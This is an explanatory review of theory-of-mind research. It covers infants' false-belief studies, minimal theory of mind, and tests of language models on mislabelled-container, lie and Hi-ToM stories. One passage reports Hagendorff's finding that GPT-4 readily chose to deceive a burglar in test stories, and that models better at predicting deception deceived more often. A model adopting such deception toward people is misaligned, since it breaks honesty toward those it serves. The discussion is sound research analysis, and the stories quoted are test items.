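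These results call for caution. Each average comes from 15 infants, and the researchers excluded another 25, mostly for fussiness or inattention. Hyun-joo Song co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent replication. Other laboratories have failed to replicate several findings about infants' grasp of false beliefs. Jin and colleagues point out that many of these failures involved a different measure, in which infants look ahead to where someone will act. They suggest that some of the failures with looking times came from accidental changes in procedure.

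Even if the looking times are reliable, researchers disagree about what the infants understood. Song and her colleagues take the results as evidence that infants attribute false beliefs and expect relevant communication to correct them. Perner and Ruffman had proposed that infants in earlier experiments might be following the last-seen rule as a regularity in where people search, without attributing beliefs to them. The rule predicts the wrong place after the informative remark, because the searcher last saw the ball in the box. Defenders of this explanation would have to add that people look where someone has just told them a thing is.

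Later work makes such additions less parsimonious. *Infants understand that only in social interaction language updates an agent's false belief* tested whether 84 infants expect a remark to correct a searcher only if she can make it out. According to the title, they do. *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs of Their Communicative Partner* measured pointing, which avoids having to interpret long looks. In an exploratory analysis, 18-month-olds pointed to the right container more often for a partner who had wrong information than for one who had none. A partner with no information could still find the object half the time by guessing, whereas a misinformed one would always go to the wrong place. If the finding holds up, infants distinguish being wrong from not knowing, a distinction missing from the "ignorance means you get it wrong" rule.

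These results don't show that infants can judge whom someone will trust. The helper always told the truth, and the searcher had no reason to doubt her. An infant could have got every condition right by expecting the searcher to look where she was last told the ball was or, if she hadn't been told, where she last saw it. In the informative condition, even an infant who assumed that the searcher knew where the ball was would have expected her to reach for the cup.

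The results also seem inconsistent with Mitchell's. Infants seemed to expect the searcher to accept a remark that contradicted what she had seen, while children of five and nine often expected the character to reject such a remark. Looking times and considered judgements may draw on different processes. The situations also differed, since the infants always watched the change that made the remark true and never heard a false one. Testing both age groups on the same story, with true and false remarks, could help separate these explanations.

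### When children distrust a liar

In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) ran three studies of how three- to five-year-olds treat testimony that may be false. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred a kind speaker's testimony to a mean speaker's. In the second, the experimenter described the speaker as a liar, and only children aged four and over showed that they understood the liar's statements were false. In the third, the children learned that the speaker meant to deceive them. The ability to recognise this lie emerged at around four and kept improving over the next two years.

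The authors conclude that vigilance towards deception has three separate components. A child can prefer nice people without concluding that a nasty person's statement is false, and can learn that a liar says false things without being able to infer from someone's intentions that he is about to lie.

Three-year-olds can grasp that a statement is false, so their failures on these tasks have another cause. *Epistemology for Beginners* reports that three-year-olds could find the right box when they learned that a puppet's statement about it was mistaken. They did equally well when the experimenter reported the puppet's mistaken belief, but they answered only 22% of standard false-belief questions correctly. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, attribute preschoolers' trouble with liars to a trusting stance that supports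 ordinary conversation. On this view, young children don't expect people to make false statements, even though they can represent them.

These studies concern what the child herself should believe. To predict that someone else will be deceived, she has to use that person's trust in the speaker rather than her own, as in the popcorn example. A five-year-old who knows that the boy with the biscuit tin is a liar should still predict that a visitor who has just met him will believe him. If she assumes the visitor shares her distrust, she makes the same kind of error as Mitchell's adults, but about the speaker's character. We therefore can't use the age at which children stop believing a known liar to infer when they can predict that he will fool someone else.

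### Minimal theory of mind

Infants who track others' beliefs may do so without representing beliefs at all. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill propose how this could work in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (2009). They argue that people have one system for tracking beliefs that is fast but inflexible, and another that is flexible but takes effort. They compare these systems with the ways people keep track of number. Infants can keep exact track of about three objects without counting, and adults retain that ability, but larger exact numbers require a system that children take years to learn.

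Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, set out what the fast system might represent. Someone who rejects foul-smelling food will usually avoid toxins without knowing what a toxin is. Butterfill and Apperly look for something that could stand in for belief as smell stands in for toxicity.

They build the theory from four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals, where a goal is an outcome and not a thought in someone's head.
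2. A person can't direct an action at an object that she has not encountered. To encounter an object is roughly to have it nearby, in adequate light and with nothing opaque in the way.
3. A person registers an object at a place if and only if she most recently encountered it there. Her action on the object will succeed only if the registration is correct.
4. A person acts as if the object were where she registers it.

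In the Sally–Anne task, Sally last encountered the ball in the basket, so she registers it there. By the fourth principle, she will go to the basket. The last-seen rule gives the same prediction, but the theory adds an inner state that comes between what a person encounters and what she does, and that applies to all her goal-directed actions. Like a belief, a registration can be incorrect and can cause action.

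By definition, a registration cannot come from testimony. In Song's experiment, the searcher hears "The ball is in the cup!" but does not see the ball there. She last encountered it in the box, so she still registers it there, and an observer who applied only the four principles would expect her to reach for the box. The infants appeared to expect her to reach for the cup. A false report is even harder to explain in terms of registration, because nobody can have encountered a ball in a place where it has never been.

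A registration can represent a belief that someone got from being told something, since "The searcher registers the ball in the cup" has the right form whether the ball is there or not. The difficulty is explaining how the registration arises. Butterfill and Apperly explicitly allow further principles, with later ones overriding earlier ones when they conflict. One could therefore add a fifth principle, that a person registers an object wherever someone has just told her it is. The theory would then fit Song's results and would also cover simple lies about where things are.

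With that addition, however, the theory contains the last-message rule and predicts that the searcher will believe a known liar as readily as a friend. The theory could be extended again to let her register the speaker as unreliable, since Butterfill and Apperly say that registrations might extend to properties other than location. But simply marking a speaker as unreliable or not can't reproduce Nadia's case, in which partial trust in Tom has to be combined with the chance that the jar's contents have changed. Butterfill and Apperly also say that registrations, unlike beliefs, do not interact in arbitrarily complex ways. A version with graded trust and a way to combine sources would amount to an evidence model, and would lose the simplicity that was the reason for proposing the theory.

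Even with a principle for testimony, the minimal theory can't account for some lies. Registrations relate people to actual objects, so they can't involve things that have never existed. If the boy tells his sister that there is a cake in the cupboard and no such cake exists, she has nothing to register. Butterfill and Apperly emphasise another limit, which is mistakes about identity. Suppose a tenant meets her landlord for the first time at her door and he tells her that he is the plumber. She may go on looking for the landlord. On the minimal theory, she has just encountered the landlord, so she registers him at the door and her search makes no sense. Butterfill and Apperly also exclude false beliefs that involve quantification, such as a belief about how many people there are.

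Butterfill and Apperly do not claim that registration explains all belief reasoning, or that infants definitely use it. In slides titled *Joint Action and the Emergence of Mindreading*, they include Song's study in a list of infant abilities that need explaining. In a later reply to critics, *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (2016), they argue that minimal mindreading is compatible with more sophisticated behaviour that also draws on general knowledge and on executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions. An infant's understanding of speech might supply what the four principles lack.

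Jin and colleagues prefer the view that a single flexible system for understanding minds emerges early and grows more reliable with age. Their data count against the four principles alone, but not against a version that adds a principle for testimony. To separate that version from an evidence model, an experimenter could first let the searcher discover that the helper's last few remarks were false. If the helper then said "The ball is in the cup!", an infant who used the extended record would still expect the searcher to reach for the cup, whereas an infant who considered how much the searcher trusted the helper should expect her to reach for the box.

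## Language models and the mislabelled container

The bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is based on the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer published in 1987. As with the M&M box that held a key, the outside misleads someone who hasn't looked inside, and the last-message rule predicts her mistake.

Language models get the task as a written story. Because the story quotes the label, and the word on the label is the right answer, it is even easier to pass by repeating that word. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether models that pass are doing more than this.

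### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven language models 40 newly written tasks, half about mislabelled containers and half about objects that someone had moved. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models' training data predated September 2021, so it probably did not include the stories.

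In the final version of the study, published in 2024, each task consisted of eight scenarios. In the main one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she has never seen before, doesn't look inside, and reads the label "chocolate". Three controls change the story so that she has a true belief. The other four scenarios repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each scenario, the model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam would tell a friend she had found. It solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right.

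The controls are meant to detect predictors that rely on shortcuts. In the table, a predictor that uses the rule "ignorance means error" counts Sam as ignorant if she hasn't looked in the bag.

| What happens to Sam | Right answer | Predictor reports the facts | Predictor assumes that ignorance means error | Last-message rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the label "chocolate" | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
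| She looks inside, then reads the label "chocolate" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| She reads the label "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| She reads the label "chocolate", then a cousin she believes tells her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn |

GPT-4, the most recent model in the study, solved 75% of the 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies, although those children had taken different tests. He suggested that something like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training on language.

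Each of the three shortcuts gives the wrong answer in at least one row, so none of them can solve a whole task. But a predictor can get every row right by combining two rules: Sam believes what she saw in the bag or, if she hasn't looked, the last thing she read or heard. The cousin always calls after Sam has read the label, so the predictor never has to weigh the call against the label.

GPT-4 did worst on the popcorn task when Sam looked inside the bag and then read the label, the scenario in which the last-message rule gives the wrong answer. She told her friend about popcorn in 88.5% of 1,000 completions and about chocolate in 11.5%. In the other scenarios Kosinski reports for this bag, at least 99.6% of the completions about her belief were correct.

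### False directions and planted labels

In Kosinski's stories, nobody means to deceive Sam. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) uses stories about deliberate deception, which address the model as "you" and make it the deceiver. In the false-recommendation items, one room holds a cheap object and another holds a very expensive one. A visitor who wants to see the expensive object asks where it is, and "you" point to the wrong room. In the false-label items, "you" stick a label naming the expensive object on the box with the cheap one, then leave before the visitor comes in. The misleading information is false testimony in the first case and planted evidence in the second.

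The model had to say where the visitor would look. Over 240 versions of each item, GPT-4 answered correctly 99.17% of the time for the false recommendation and 97.50% for the false label. The last-message rule also gives the right answer in both cases.

In Hagendorff's harder versions, a third person warns the visitor that "you" plan to trick him. The visitor should now look in the other place, and GPT-4 gave that answer 95.42% of the time in the recommendation version and 98.75% in the label version. Hagendorff calls these second-order items because the visitor must consider what "you" intend, although the question still concerns only one mind.

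The last-message rule fails when there is a warning, because the last message to name a place is the lie. But the visitor now goes where the expensive object really is, so a predictor who just reports the facts will get the answer right. Neither shortcut gives the right answer both with and without the warning. A predictor could still get both versions right with the rule that people go where they are sent unless someone has warned them. The scoring also assumes that the visitor believes the warning, though nothing in the stories shows whether he does.

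Hagendorff tested separately whether models would choose to mislead. In the story, the visitor is now a burglar who wants to steal the expensive object, and "you" want to prevent this. GPT-4 chose the wrong room in 98.33% of cases when asked which one it would point out, and it chose to put the label on the wrong box every time. Because the story supplied the aim, this shows that the model could choose a deceptive means to a given end, not that it tends to deceive. Across the ten models in the study, those that were better at predicting the effects of a deception also chose to deceive more often. The correlations were 0.61 for recommendations and 0.67 for labels, but Hagendorff advises caution because there were only ten models.

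### Ullman's altered stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) was a quick reply to Kosinski's first version, from February 2023. Ullman took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered them so that the original answer was no longer right. He then measured the probability the model gave to each possible next word. For the unaltered popcorn story, the model gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of following "She believes that the bag is full of".

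Four of his changes concern the label. A fifth concerns a location story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Last-seen rule | Last-message rule | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Undecided | No prediction | No prediction | Chocolate (98%) |
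| A trusted friend tells Sam beforehand that the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | No prediction | Chocolate | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam packed the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate (87%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | Box | Basket | Box | Basket (97%) |

With the transparent bag, Sam reads the label but can also see the popcorn, so the last-message rule fails. GPT-3.5 did better when Ullman tested for her belief indirectly, by saying that she was delighted to have found the bag and asking what she loved eating. "Popcorn" then led "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. He had first reported the opposite result, and he traced the difference to an extra space in his prompt, so this test is weak evidence for either side.

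If Sam can't read, she learns nothing from the label. The last-message rule, applied properly, then gives no prediction, so this change defeats a cruder shortcut, which is to repeat whatever the label says. It is also the least satisfactory of the five changes, because Sam has no evidence for popcorn either, and the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" can't easily be completed to say that she has no idea. Ullman asks only that the model not settle on chocolate.

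Before Sam enters the room, the trusted friend tells her that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label. The story states that Sam believes her friend, and then she reads the label. The last-message rule fails here because the label comes last. In Kosinski's story, the label comes before the cousin's message, so GPT-4's success there doesn't show that it would have passed here. Ullman found more generally that GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on when the character read the label, and tended to be wrong when she read it at the end of the story.

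When Sam has packed the bag and written the label herself, she learns nothing from reading the label. The last-seen rule works here because the last thing she saw go into the bag was popcorn, but the last-message rule fails because it treats every message as new information, even one that the reader wrote.

Mark's phone call has the opposite effect. John last saw the cat in the basket, so the last-seen rule fails, but the last-message rule gives the right answer. The wording is flawed because Ullman kept a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even though Mark had told him on the phone what was going to happen.

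GPT-3.5's answers match the last-message rule in the stories about labels and the last-seen rule in the story about the cat, so neither rule fits all of them. In every case, the model gave the answer that would have been right if Ullman had not changed the story.

None of the altered stories ends with a false belief. A predictor that only reported the facts would have passed all of them except the one in which Sam can't read, and would have failed the originals. So the altered stories are informative only for a model that also passes the originals. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply in which Kosinski objected that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks and designed eight true-belief scenarios from them. But later in 2023 Kosinski added true-belief controls to his own tasks, and the models' scores fell.

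### People and the same alterations

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption with 757 people. It used three stories about a moved object, each in its original form and with four of Ullman's alterations. About 50 people answered each version.

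People failed two of the alterations. In one, the containers were transparent, so the character could see the object as soon as she came back. In the other, the object was on top of the furniture, not inside it. Participants often said she would look where she had left it, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Strachan and colleagues note that in both stories she can correct her belief only after she returns. Participants may also have taken the question to be about where she would head first, before looking around.

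Both GPT models failed when one character told the other by phone that she was going to move the object, and people did better. This alteration, which involves testimony, therefore best supports Ullman's criticism of the models. Failing with transparent containers is weak evidence that someone lacks a theory of mind, at least in stories about where a person will look.

### New stories for reasoning models

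Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so later models may have learned the answers in training. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles. They gave these stories to four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini), which are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. They also tested Claude with its thinking switched off.

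They kept Ullman's codes for the stories:

- **1A:** A see-through box holds children's toys, but the label says "nike shoes".
- **1B:** A driver who can't read comes to a road sign.
- **1C:** A friend tells Jake that there are toys in the box and that he should ignore the label.
- **1D:** Jake packs the toys and labels the box himself.
- **2A:** While Adu is out, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium.
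- **2B:** Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.
- **2C:** Lin phones Adu to say that he is going to move the flower from the chest to the suitcase.

Each code stands for a single story with two questions, which makes 14 questions per model. An answer could earn zero, half or one mark, depending partly on its reasoning. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story about what the person who moved the flower thinks, but they report no scores for it. The marks for each kind of story add up to the following totals.

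| Model | 1A to 1D: label or sign (out of 8) | 2C: phone call (out of 2) | 2A and 2B: object in plain view (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude, thinking off | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With so few questions, the order of the models means little, and the wording may explain some of the lost marks. Outside the plain-view stories, GPT-5 failed completely only on the question of which way the driver would turn, but the driver can't read the sign and so has no reason to go either way. In story 1C, the models had to judge whether it was true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, "is delighted to find it". DeepSeek R1 inferred that Jake knew the box held toys and so shouldn't be delighted, but then mistook the statement for part of the story and answered "true".

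The reasoning models' successes are harder to explain by a shortcut than GPT-4's success on the original popcorn story. The last-message rule fails when Jake's friend has warned him about the label and when Jake packed the box himself, and the last-seen rule fails in the phone-call story. Reporting the facts would work in all three stories, but it fails in the Sally–Anne task, where every model in the study got full marks on questions about one person's belief. The models must have been doing something more flexible than applying any one of these rules, though they may have used different rules for different kinds of story.

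With its thinking off, Claude made the mistake about the self-packed box that Ullman's work suggests it would. It answered that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes, and added, "The label would override his memory of what he put inside." This is nearly a statement of the last-message rule, applied to a message Jake had written himself. When the researchers asked why, the model reversed its answer, pointing out that Jake had just packed the toys and knew the label was wrong, and it received half marks.

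The models' near-total failure on the plain-view stories looks worse than it is. Strachan's participants failed similar stories, even though people can picture a room. This counts against De Haan and colleagues' suggestion that a solver has to picture the scene to notice that the flower is visible, which is hard for a model that works with text. In Ullman's version with the cat, John also looks around when he returns, but the new version omits this. Without that detail, someone who says that Adu will look for his flower on the chest may just mean that he will try there first.

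That defence is weaker for the question of where Adu thinks the flower is once he is in the room. In its reasoning about the chest, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and went straight to what Adu had last known, without considering what he could now see. This suggests that the familiar plot influenced the answer.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results may not hold for models released since. Larger sets of questions would make the results more reliable. *CogToM* (2026), a broad collection of theory-of-mind tests for language models, includes the unexpected-contents task and extends it to questions about what one person thinks another believes.

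### Pattern matching

Ullman argues that GPT-3.5 made these errors because it had learned what usually comes after such stories, not how beliefs work. His best evidence is a question about where Mark, who had just taken the cat out of the basket himself, thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket. In stories of this kind, that is usually the right answer for the character who didn't see the cat being moved.

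Ullman argues that failures like this should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should credit it with over 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the easy answers. For the same reason, he doubts that a large public set of altered stories would settle the matter. Developers could train a model on the stories, and the model would then pass without showing what it had learned.

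Kosinski argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects this choice. Children see far less text than language models do, and we have other reasons to think that children's minds work like ours. The same score can therefore be good evidence that a child has a theory of mind but poor evidence that a model does.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect pattern matching. A model trained on false-belief tasks should attribute false beliefs everywhere, even when the container is transparent, so they suggest treating that error as a sign of explicit training. But Strachan's participants made the same error in stories about moved objects, presumably without any such training, so the error alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

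### Missing links

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested another explanation, that a model might handle beliefs well but miss one of the small inferences the task requires. To work out that a transparent container won't fool anyone, a model must infer that a person who reads the label also looks at the container, and that a person who looks at it recognises what is inside.

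Pi and colleagues therefore wrote the links into the text, one at a time. They used 14 stories in which a character is delighted to find a mislabelled transparent container, and ran each wording 20 times per story. The model had to choose which of two foods the character loves, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the story adds to the transparent container | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
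|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |

The bottom two rows are controls. Saying that the character recognises what is written on the container adds as much text as saying that she recognises what is inside, so the extra length can't explain the jump to 90%. The visualising control mentions her mind without saying that she has identified the food, and it produces only part of the improvement.

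Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns. The added sentence brought its score close to the 90% that Kosinski had reported for unaltered containers, without making the stories more like the standard task. Keller and Eisenmann go further and attribute many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, since a model trained only on text has no visual data about transparent bags.

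The table does not support that reading very well. Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Telling it that the character had recognised the contents did help, but that is a fact about her mind. An evidence model has to infer what a person concludes from what is in front of her, and here Pi and colleagues had to supply that inference. They themselves say that such inferences are arguably crucial parts of a theory of mind.

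GPT-4 could sometimes infer that a character recognises what she sees. In Kosinski's control, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and GPT-4 nearly always answered correctly even though the story doesn't say that she recognises the popcorn. The gap may therefore be narrower than a general failure to make this inference, and may have to do with glancing at a transparent container whose label catches the eye. The two studies asked different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

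### An unsteady search for the answer

De Haan and colleagues offer a third explanation, that models often have what they need to solve these stories but don't reliably find the right line of thought. They draw on earlier research which found that training a model to reason mainly helps it reach answers it could already produce some of the time. On this view, an odd detail in the story distracts the model, and reasoning before answering makes the distraction less damaging.

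Claude's scores fit this account. On the label, sign and phone-call stories, it got 10 out of 10 with thinking and 7 without. But switching off its thinking made little difference on the Strange Stories, a more straightforward test of lies, jokes and misunderstandings.

The reversal about the shoe box is weaker support than it seems. Claude's second answer began "You're right to question this!", so it may have changed its answer because "Why?" suggested a mistake. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the same question makes Claude abandon a correct answer.

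An unsteady search should also produce mixed results, but the models failed the plain-view stories almost every time, so de Haan and colleagues need their separate suggestion about picturing the scene to explain this. They say they can't measure how much reasoning contributes, and that Claude with its thinking off is not the same as the model before its reasoning training.

Pattern matching is still the best explanation of GPT-3.5's answers, which kept the familiar ending whatever Ullman changed. An unsteady search better explains the reasoning models' answers to the label stories, which were usually right even though the material was new and the label suggested the wrong answer.

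### Weighting testimony by credibility

The popcorn and shoe-box stories both state that the character believes her friend, so the predictor doesn't have to work out whether she would. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose a formal theory in which the predictor also has to judge credibility. They argue that inferring someone's belief requires reconstructing what she came across, in what order, from whom and how credible each source was. They use the popcorn bag as their example, and say that models which fail the trusted-friend version rely too heavily on the most recent or most noticeable signal.

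In their theory, the predictor builds a small graph of the situation. Some points stand for people and others for states of the world, including ones that aren't real, such as the bag containing chocolate. Weighted arrows between the points represent attitudes such as belief or trust. The graph also records what each person could observe and how credible the sources are.

The predictor generates candidate graphs and checks how well each explains what the person does. Candidate $j$ gets a fit score $f_j$ between 0 and 1. Gurney and Marsella require only that confidence never falls as the predictor tries more candidates, and that it is always at least as high as the best fit so far. One formula that meets these conditions is

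$$C_\ell = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{\ell}(1-f_j)$$

where $C_\ell$ is the confidence after $\ell$ candidates. The predictor stops once confidence passes an upper threshold. If it reaches its limit on the number of candidates while confidence is still below a lower threshold, it rejects the result, and the failed attempt influences later ones.

Confidence here measures whether Sam's behaviour makes sense, not whether she holds a particular belief. Suppose she smiles when she picks up the bag. A graph in which she believes it holds chocolate might fit her smile at 0.6, and one in which she believes it holds popcorn at 0.5. After both, confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, although there is little reason to prefer chocolate. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge this. The fit scores determine which candidate is preferred.

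They contrast their theory with Bayesian theory of mind, which they say generally takes beliefs as given. That understates what the food-truck model does, since it derives the student's beliefs from what he can see. But they are right that the model doesn't account for source credibility.

The theory is less specific about how to combine sources. Credibility matters, but whoever implements the theory must choose the exact formulas. In the popcorn example, the friend's word overrides the label because it is more credible. The simpler rule "she believes the source she trusts most" gives the same answer, but it failed in the earlier popcorn calculation once a second friend spoke up. Gurney and Marsella provide a program that runs the theory, which shows that its definitions are consistent with each other but not that people or language models reason this way.

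To test whether a language model weighs credibility, a story could show the friend's record and leave out the sentence that says Sam believes her. In one version, the friend was right about all of the last twenty bags, and in another she was right about only ten. The label and the friend's words would be the same in both, but the model's answer should move from popcorn towards chocolate in the second.

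## Lies in automatically generated stories

Ullman and de Haan each tested models on a handful of stories, because someone had to write each story and decide on the right answer. Researchers who want hundreds of stories usually have a program write them and work out the answers, so its programmers must decide in advance which characters will believe what others tell them.

### How a program keeps track of beliefs

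A story generator of this kind works from a short list of actions. In the simplest version, people enter a room, move an object from one container to another, and leave. For each action, the programmer specifies when it can happen and what it changes. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, give the example of Beth leaving a kitchen, which is possible only if she is in it. When she leaves, their program updates three sets of records:

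- **The world:** Beth is no longer in the kitchen.
- **First-order beliefs:** Everyone in the kitchen now believes that she has gone. Anyone elsewhere goes on believing that she is there.
- **Second-order beliefs:** Everyone in the kitchen believes that the others there know she has gone and that people elsewhere don't. Anyone elsewhere assumes that nothing has happened.

The program prints a sentence for each action and then reads the answers to its questions off these records.

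Le, Boureau and Nickel published one of the best-known sets of such stories, ToMi, in 2019. Its characters can only enter, leave and move objects, so every false belief in it comes from a missed observation, and the last-seen rule is enough to answer questions about one person's belief. The right answer is always one of the last two containers in the story.

ToMi's characters never talk to each other, probably because ToMi follows the Sally–Anne task, in which nobody tells Sally anything. Communication is also harder to program. If Anne moves a ball in front of Sally, the programmer can assume that Sally believes what she sees. If Anne tells Sally where the ball is, the programmer has to decide whether Sally believes her and whether Anne expects to be believed.

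ToMi has given odd results even without communication in its stories. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a paraphrased version for o3-mini, a model whose amount of reasoning can be adjusted. At the lowest setting, it answered 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions correctly. At the highest, it answered 99.5% and 28.5% correctly. Its average stayed at 64%, but with more reasoning it attributed false beliefs much more often, including on most true-belief questions. Pang and colleagues had proposed this error as a sign that a model was trained on such tests.

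Faulty answers in ToMi itself may explain part of this. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rederived ToMi's second-order answers from the dataset's records of who did what. The new answers matched the published ones for all 550 questions that ToMi classes as requiring theory of mind, but for only 68% of the other 1,448.

### Hi-ToM and its trust rule

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added lies to automatically generated stories. Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In a chapter, the characters enter a room that has an object in a container. One by one, they move the object or leave it alone, and then go out. Afterwards, some characters may make claims designed to deceive others about where an object is. Everyone hears a public claim, but only one listener hears a private one. The stories also include irrelevant sentences, such as "Benjamin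 lost his watch".

Each story comes with five questions, from zero order (where the object really is) to fourth order ("Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?"). The model chooses from 15 containers, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

To give each question a single answer, He and colleagues assume that a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than she did. They reason that the listener can't know what changed after she left, but someone who stayed longer might. They also assume that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them.

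The model reads a list of assumptions along with each story. In substance, they are:

1. Characters witness everything that happens in a room until they leave it.
2. A character can infer what another one thinks only if they have been in the same room or have communicated.
3. Everyone tends to lie, and what people tell others does not change what they believe themselves. People tend to trust someone who left the room later than they did, and everyone knows the order in which people left.
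4. Everyone knows that anyone can hear a public claim and that outsiders can't hear a private one.

The assumption that speakers expect to be believed is missing from this list, although it affects some of the answers.

### Who believes Aiden?

In one of the paper's sample stories, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and then Benjamin leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it back to the red treasure chest and leaves last. Aiden then publicly claims that the pear is in a blue drawer.

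| Character | Last saw the pear in | Left before Aiden? | Believes it is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin | Blue suitcase | Yes | Blue drawer |
| Aiden | Blue crate | He is the speaker | Blue crate |
| Isabella | Red treasure chest | No | Red treasure chest |

All these answers follow from the list. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe Aiden because he left after them. Isabella left after Aiden, so she relies on what she saw, and she is the only one who is right. Aiden doesn't believe his own claim about the pear, but he is also wrong about where it is, because he didn't see Isabella move it.

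The last-seen rule fails for the three who believe Aiden, and the last-message rule fails for Isabella. A predictor can get everyone right by using the order in which people left to choose the rule for each listener.

The list also determines the answers to some second-order questions. For example, Isabella thinks that Emma thinks the pear is in the blue drawer, because Isabella heard the claim and knows that Emma left before Aiden.

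He and colleagues assume that speakers expect to be believed, so Aiden should think that Isabella thinks the pear is in the blue drawer. But the list supports a different answer. Aiden knows that Isabella left after him, so he should expect her not to trust him. When he last saw her, the pear was in the blue crate, and if he assumes that nothing has changed since, he will think that she thinks it is still there. A model that reasons carefully from the list could therefore give an answer that is wrong under He and colleagues' assumption.

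The list also doesn't settle where Emma thinks Isabella believes the pear is. Emma can work out that Isabella doesn't trust Aiden, and she last saw Isabella in a room where the pear was in the suitcase, which suggests that Emma thinks Isabella believes it is still there. But Emma now believes that the pear is in the drawer and knows that Isabella was the last to leave, so she could sensibly assume that Isabella saw it in the drawer.

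The published answers also have problems at these orders. He et al. released each question twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. You et al. found that 138 of the 600 questions have different "right" answers in the two copies. Of these, 35 are second order, 48 third order and 55 fourth order, with none at zero or first order. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of every question can score at most 88.5% over the full set.

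### Results from 2023

He and colleagues tested four models in June 2023. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Direct answer, no lies | Direct answer, lies | Step by step, no lies | Step by step, lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.4 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.7 |
| Claude-instant | 49.3 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| Guanaco 65B | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.0 |

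Lies lowered GPT-4's score by 4.6 points when it answered directly and by 8.3 when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helped it only when nobody lied. He et al. suggest that more steps give a false claim more chances to mislead the model. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because reasoning step by step improved its score on stories with lies by nine points.

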